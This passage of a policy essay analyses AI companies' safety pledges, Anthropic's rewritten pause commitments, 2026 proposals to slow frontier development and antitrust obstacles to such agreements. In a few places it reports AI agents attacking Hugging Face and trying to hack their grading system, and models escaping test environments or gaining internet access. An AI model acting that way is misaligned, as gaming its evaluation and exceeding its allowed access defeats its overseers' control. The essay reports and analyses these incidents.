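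The largest difference between these games and a race for a decisive lead in AI is probably the size of the prize. If a lone defector in the easy eight-round game got 135 points instead of 63, the trust needed to cooperate would rise from 19 to 100 percent. If the prize stayed at 63 points but the loss from trusting a defector were ten times as large, the trust needed would rise to 70 percent. A company that fears permanent defeat faces both a larger prize and a larger loss, at a scale no laboratory has tested. The high rates of cooperation in the easy games are therefore a poor guide to such a race, though they may be a fair guide to smaller promises, such as sharing safety research, where a company that is let down can recover.

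Cooperation also depends on how quickly players can respond to each other. In an experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, players cooperated far more when they could change their choices at any moment instead of waiting for the next round. A player who defected gained little before the other responded, so players had less reason to defect first. A pause in AI development would resemble this faster game if inspectors could find a breach within days, but not if a company could train in secret for months.

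## What AI companies promised, kept and rewrote

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, and outsiders can now check some of them. The companies have published evidence that they carried out many of the easier ones. There is less evidence that they have kept promises to hold back while rivals carry on. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, largely because of what it expected other companies to do.

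### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed, for example, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nobody set up a system to monitor whether they did.

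Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories by dividing the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt from the pledge. The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company could affect its score by choosing what to publish.

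The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 percent.

A company could score zero without breaking its promise. Only the promise about public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well but not say how, because a description could help thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models. The pledge also originally covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A company that never built such a model had little to comply with.

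The low score for weight security is especially weak evidence of defection, since keeping this promise is usually in the company's own interest. High scores don't show that the pledges worked either, because a company that red-teamed its models might have done so without a pledge. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did to fulfil each promise and whether they changed their behaviour. Their study also covers a single period, so it can't show whether compliance fell as competition grew. A company could also keep nearly all of these promises without falling far behind a rival that broke them.

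### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would state the thresholds at which the company would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

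Anthropic had already published a framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Naver and Magic followed later in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 in February 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it that August. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such frameworks by early 2026. By that count, at least four of the original 16 signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline.

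Some signatories probably gave publishing a framework a low priority and expected no penalty for missing the date. Fear of rivals is a less likely explanation, since a company gives away little by publishing one. The other half of the Seoul promise, refusing to deploy a model that is too dangerous, could be far more expensive. It resembles the promise Anthropic had made on its own eight months earlier.

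### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. In September 2023 it promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was meant for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined, so it was unclear exactly what would trigger or end a pause several model generations later.

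The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. Under the 2023 version, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The company could now relax its safeguards because it expected a rival to behave badly soon, even if none had yet done so.

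Anthropic also relaxed some smaller requirements, and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full evaluations, instead of three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more tests, but no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not require them |
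| March 2025 | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security does not have to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by users was the greater danger |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see complete risk reports, instead of everyone with regular clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

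None of these reasons involves competitors. They suggest that Anthropic found its rules clumsy, as Anthropic (2026) also implied when it reviewed the policy's first year and admitted some lapses, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late. But two of the changes came at convenient moments. Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations just after missing it, and it exempted sophisticated insiders in the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect. A company that wanted to avoid an expensive requirement might have made the same changes and given the same reasons.

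Anthropic did introduce the ASL-3 safeguards. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The company says the policy pushed it to develop them, which is evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what a company does. It also says the cost was reasonable.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The company separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It moved security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves to the recommendations. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

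Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published the same day. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic therefore couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models came out before it ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels alone. The post quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

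Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy was also becoming harder to apply. It set a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing aims of their own. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said it was getting harder to be confident. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised the year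 before. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement to explain.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They also note that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason to hide that it had reached a threshold, since admitting it would require a pause. Version 3.0 requires regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it is going ahead despite the risks it has found, including risks from some models it uses only internally.

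Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted more public scrutiny than admitting to high risk in a report will. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now feel free to weaken them. Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Such promises would be a relatively small burden, so competition does not explain why they are missing.

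### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. These promises appear in an appendix to version 3.0 and, with the same conditions, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. This can happen if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

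| What Anthropic believes | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
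| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and cannot make the argument, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing further |

The last row follows from the other three, though it does not appear in the appendix. It includes the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which a careless rival is close behind.

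Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. If Anthropic didn't know what its rivals were doing, the old policy kept it bound, while the new one leaves it free to continue until it has strong evidence about all of them. If it had five close competitors and were independently 95 percent sure about each, it would be only 77 percent sure about all five, and the appendix doesn't specify whether that would count as strong evidence.

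Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead also weakens as the company keeps it, because delaying shrinks its lead. Suppose Anthropic leads by six months, considers a lead of less than two months insignificant, and delays while its rivals work at full speed. After about four months, it would be free to resume, whether or not it has the safety argument.

Anthropic decides for itself which row of the table applies. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers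 highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. These experts can publish criticism but can't stop a release. A separate yearly outside review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect, so a competitor that relied on one of these promises might get no warning. But Anthropic has strengthened some of the checks since February. In April it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

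In the same month, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and it now says in the policy that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Rivals can learn something about the company's intentions from this wording, but they can't hold the company to it.

### A threshold that is hard to see

These promises depend on Anthropic noticing when it has a highly capable model, and the company has found that difficult. It revised its definition of one in April and again in July. In the policy's example of a doubled pace, new chips and better methods that would normally multiply the effective resources behind a model by 9 in a year instead multiply them by 81, which is two years of progress in one. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before such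 help. Progress must also seem likely to accelerate further.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. So people who had seen the confidential data, and had no obvious reason to deceive each other, could not be sure whether the condition in Anthropic's promise applied.

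Anthropic announced in a filing to the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models. It was still "evaluating the implications". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

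An earlier version of the filing warned that Anthropic might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November the company added that this had already happened. Such delays are a serious weakness in any if-then commitment, because a company that learns it has crossed a line only after starting work on its next model is too late to keep its promise to stop there.

If Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, its obligations under the appendix depend on how close its competitors are and how safe they are. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei called the company's steps voluntary, which suggests that Anthropic didn't think the appendix required them. Anthropic paused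 nine months after giving up its promise to do so. Its rivals could not have counted on the pause in advance, whereas a promise they believed might have influenced their own plans.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's safety promises depend on what other developers do. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

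Google DeepMind argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards benefit society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It did not say how many others would have to adopt them or how it would check.

These differences affect how easily doubts about rivals can become self-fulfilling. OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards only if another developer has actually gone ahead, so suspicion alone is not enough. Anthropic's 2024 exception required only that a rival was about to do so. Google DeepMind's wording is so open that almost any doubt could justify a change, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the company had broken its word.

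OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless developer also limits how far its standards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful company in the industry. If every other developer adopted the same clause, they could all reduce their safeguards to just above those of one reckless company, provided each judged that its own reduction added little to the total risk. Even if each judgement were correct, the combined reductions could be dangerous.

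### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center's evidence includes Anthropic's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The Center also alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, so they don't all object to the same thing.

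The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate about pausing. The word "quietly" does not fit the February rewrite, because Anthropic published the new text and a long explanation on the day it took effect. It fits the November announcement about automated research better, because Zinner found that announcement in a securities filing but found no separate one in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Williams and Freund make the more precise criticism that many people had taken the promise to pause as binding despite the exception, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

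Amodei's essay of 30 November defends Anthropic's record in general terms. He concedes that the company has surely made many mistakes, but says it has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also writes that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

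The affair gives some idea of what a company loses by withdrawing a promise. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. But the policy change had not prevented Anthropic from holding the biggest share sale in history, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors might have paid even more without the criticism, which may also have lost Anthropic recruits or political support.

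### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic may have withdrawn the promise because it expected its rivals to defect, because it was already falling behind them, or because the promise was vague or mistaken from the start. Each explanation implies that something different would have kept the promise in place.

If Anthropic dropped its old obligations because it expected rivals to defect, it could have done so before any rival did anything wrong, and it should be willing to accept them again if its rivals become trustworthy. The policy fits both predictions. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and the appendix restores a duty to delay if all close competitors are careful. The 2024 exception for a rival that was about to pass a threshold also fits this explanation. A company in an assurance game would reason this way, even without a known last round.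 But a company that meant to race whatever its rivals did could have written the same words, just as hostile governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races also announce that they are peaceful.

"Defection" is also a loose description of what Anthropic feared. Anthropic had made its promise to the public, and OpenAI and Google had not promised to wait in return, so they could overtake a paused Anthropic without breaking any agreement with it. The Seoul commitments came closer to a common promise, but each signatory set its own thresholds, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold without crossing one of its own.

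This makes ordinary competition a serious alternative explanation. By 2026 several companies were selling similar models, and a long pause would have been expensive even if all of them had kept every promise. Anthropic's own account counts against the strongest version of this explanation, that rivals with weaker safeguards had already forced the company to choose between pausing and falling behind. But competition may have put pressure on Anthropic before it reached that point. If so, better information about rivals' intentions would not have preserved the promise, because Anthropic already knew that they intended to continue. Anthropic would also have needed them to agree to slow down, and AI companies began to discuss such an agreement publicly only later in 2026.

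There is also good evidence that the promise was badly designed. Researchers could not tell whether models had crossed the thresholds, and RAND thought the strongest security was unattainable at the time. Both problems would have existed even if Anthropic had been the only AI company, but it could then have waited for the laboratory trial to finish, or for security to improve, and lost only time. Because it had rivals, waiting might have meant losing its place at the frontier. Bad design and competition therefore both contributed, and removing either might have been enough to preserve some form of the promise.

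The published documents show what Anthropic promised, when it changed the text, who may change it again and what reasons it gave. How much each reason mattered inside the company is not clear from them, though minutes of board meetings might help to show this. The documents also cannot show whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. That would have been tested only if a model had clearly crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, and Anthropic changed the policy before it reported such a model.

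The appendix could still provide a more direct test of Anthropic's stated motive. It would require the company to delay if its safeguards were worse than those of close competitors that could show their highly capable models were safe. Anthropic would comply if it had dropped the old promise only because it distrusted its rivals, but it would probably dispute the evidence or rewrite the appendix if it simply wanted to avoid pausing.

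Anthropic has met some goals that do not depend on anybody else. It aimed to have, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. The work was useful to the company whatever its competitors did, so it had no reason to wait for them.

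## The 2026 attempts by AI companies to agree on a slower pace

Between June and November 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said publicly that AI development should slow down. Unlike these statements, an agreement to slow down would require them to trust one another, and US competition law makes such an agreement riskier to sign and easier to leave. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September covers safety checks but does not limit the pace of development.

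### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude already wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark thought that slowing AI development would probably be good if it worked, and they described what a pause would require.

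Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop development under the same conditions. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification would address doubts about secret cheating, and a clear rule for ending the pause would make it harder for a company to declare the danger over when that suits it. The terms include no penalty for cheating, so the main deterrent would be that the others would resume development, which works only if they discover the breach in time.

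Favaro and Clark assumed that companies would be strongly tempted to cheat. They wrote that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". They also noted that ways to verify other arms agreements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex process of AI arms control.

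Anthropic also said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This describes a company in an assurance game. But Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause just over three months earlier, and the new offer required nothing of it while no system existed to verify a pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Rivals could test the offer by letting inspectors confirm that they had stopped. Anthropic would then have to stop too or lose credibility, but the rivals would have to take the risk of stopping first.

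### From an employee statement to three chief executives

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

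The signatories neither promised to slow down nor asked their employers to. The statement explains that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI announced a pause in some of its own training three weeks later, so Gao's claim was too strong, at least for short pauses.

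John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. This is a good reason in an assurance game, where a company needs to know what its rivals want and whether they know what it wants. After July, it was public knowledge that many senior researchers at competing companies wanted the option to slow down. But the signatories commented in a personal capacity, and their wish for the option is weak evidence that their employers would use it.

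On 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

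Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei's explanation is that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so nobody could have used the extra time well.

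If Felstead is right, inspectors might have made a pause possible in 2023. But if other executives shared Amodei's view at the time, inspectors would have made no difference, because the companies would not have wanted a pause even if everyone joined. By 2026 Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Doubt about rivals can therefore do more damage now than in 2023, because it can prevent a slowdown that companies have come to want.

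The September essay proposes three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally governments would coordinate globally. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, but starting with the evaluators would let companies check one another before they agreed to any limits. He also wanted governments to require other companies to admit evaluators.

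Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded the same day. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk as writing, "Dario is right." They were under some pressure to respond. A few days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

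Even if sincere, these replies are little evidence of whether OpenAI and xAI would keep an agreement. In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, each company would rather everyone held back than everyone raced, so a chief executive in either game can honestly support a general slowdown. The games differ in whether a company would still hold back if it could get ahead by cheating, and neither reply addressed this.

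### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The legal obstacle is antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

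Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But some agreements, such as those to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their justification. If AI companies agree to stop developing and releasing models, a court could treat this as limiting output.

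Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction. But a company that tested this defence in court would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

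The risk depends on how companies organise the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once defined safety thresholds are met. Companies could adopt the scheme in several ways:

| Design | What would hold companies to it | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
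|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | The contracts and the auditor's findings | Lower than for a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies agree with one another to pause | Mutual promises, inspections and consequences for leaving | High, because a court could find the agreement illegal per se |
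| A statute requires companies to stop at certain thresholds | The law | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The voluntary designs that would reassure rivals most are also the hardest to defend in court. Notification duties, inspections and consequences for defection help a pause last, but they are also good evidence that an agreement exists and of what its terms are.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, which could be difficult if their only evidence is that several executives said similar things. But even a weak lawsuit may discourage companies from talking to each other about limits and inspections.

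Companies are less sure that an agreement will last when its legality is in doubt. A court would not enforce an unlawful restraint of trade, so a company might be able to leave without facing the penalties in the contract. It could also say that its lawyers insisted on leaving, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates how much the risk of a court ending an agreement could matter. A company with a continuation weight of 0.86 would keep an agreement when the prize for defecting alone was 10, because it needed a weight of only 0.78. If it also sees a 15 percent chance in each round that a court will end the agreement, its effective weight falls to about 0.73. It then does better by defecting immediately, even if it is certain that its rivals will comply for as long as the law lets them.

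A formal waiver would remove much of this risk, but it could also give companies cover for ordinary collusion. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption for AI developers and wants regulators to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. Both federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

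Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for sharing safety research or testing models together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even this kind of cooperation, so clearer rules could be useful soon. Guidance is a weaker foundation for a long agreement on pace, because state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, private plaintiffs can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw the guidance. Companies would still have reason to worry about what will happen in two years.

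### What the September accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
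2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open whether the government will later turn the measures into law. Mascellino's account mentions no deadline for setting up the checks, no penalty for failing to do so and no outside body that would decide whether a company had complied. The external auditor comes closest to filling that role but reports to the company's own board. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism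 and self-police.

Doubts about whether rivals will comply later should do little to weaken this accord. A company that pays for an audit while its rivals skip theirs loses some money and time, but it can keep developing models at full speed. It may also want the checks for its own sake, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and another such incident could be expensive. None of the duties requires a company to hold back while others advance, so there is no last round in which one signatory could exploit another's restraint.

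For the same reason, signing the accord is weak evidence of whether a company would keep a promise to slow down. The audits could later help make such a promise credible if the auditors also recorded how fast each company was developing its models and shared the results, since an auditor who reports only to a company's own board cannot reassure its competitors. The regular meetings might help companies learn what their rivals intend, but they could also lead to an antitrust suit, and the president's support would not stop a state attorney general from bringing one.

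### From an agreement to a law

Amodei's November sequel relies more on legislation. The law he proposes would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of development to keep AI systems from building their successors entirely on their own, and would regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic intends its voluntary measures as a start on this framework.

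A law would solve several of the problems with a private agreement. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and a company that expected its rivals to cheat could rely on penalties to restrain them. But Felstead considers an act of Congress both the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that slows down in November 2026 because it expects a law therefore takes a considerable risk, since it may have to wait years for one or compete without it.

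Anthropic's position on pausing also became harder to interpret. In June the company expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did so. In September Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. These statements may be compatible, because Anthropic still wanted to slow down. But a rival willing to stop completely, and to prove that it had, could no longer be sure that Anthropic would do the same.

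Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and, Amodei reported, had begun working with them by the end of November. This is a small success for a voluntary promise, although Anthropic could keep it without depending on any other company or stopping model development.

### What companies did without waiting for rivals

OpenAI paused some of its work twice without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can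 stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic also acted unilaterally when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In both simple games, a company that expects its rivals to press ahead should do the same. These pauses show that the payoffs in those games do not describe every decision to hold back.

One explanation is that a short pause can be in the company's own interest. A developer whose model has just escaped its test environment has good reasons to fix the problem before continuing, including the risk of lawsuits and of another incident, even if it knows that its rivals will never stop. OpenAI resumed after 11 days, which fits this explanation. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will stop to deal with a specific failure, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a model that seemed to be working well.

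How much of its lead a company loses by pausing also matters. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival and the rival continues at full speed, an 11-day halt would use up about 12 percent of the lead, and a six-week halt almost half. The actual losses were probably smaller, because the August pause covered only some reinforcement learning, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of one model without stopping all of its research. But if research with AI's help is progressing at nearly twice its former speed, companies can now make almost as much progress in six weeks as they used to make in three months.

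Even when a company gives up a lot of progress by pausing, the pause may be weak evidence of its motives if the company gets something in return. As an invented example, suppose any developer that pauses loses progress worth 5 and gains goodwill worth 6 from regulators, staff and customers. Even a developer that cared nothing about safety would pause. If the lost progress were worth 20, a developer would pause only if it valued the additional safety at more than 14, so rivals could learn much more from its decision.

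OpenAI and Anthropic could both gain goodwill by pausing. OpenAI was under scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's public statement against the company, and 11 days after its first sale of shares, when the news could no longer lower the price it received for them. Both companies may have paused for other reasons, but the timing gives rivals reason to be cautious about treating the pauses as proof of restraint.

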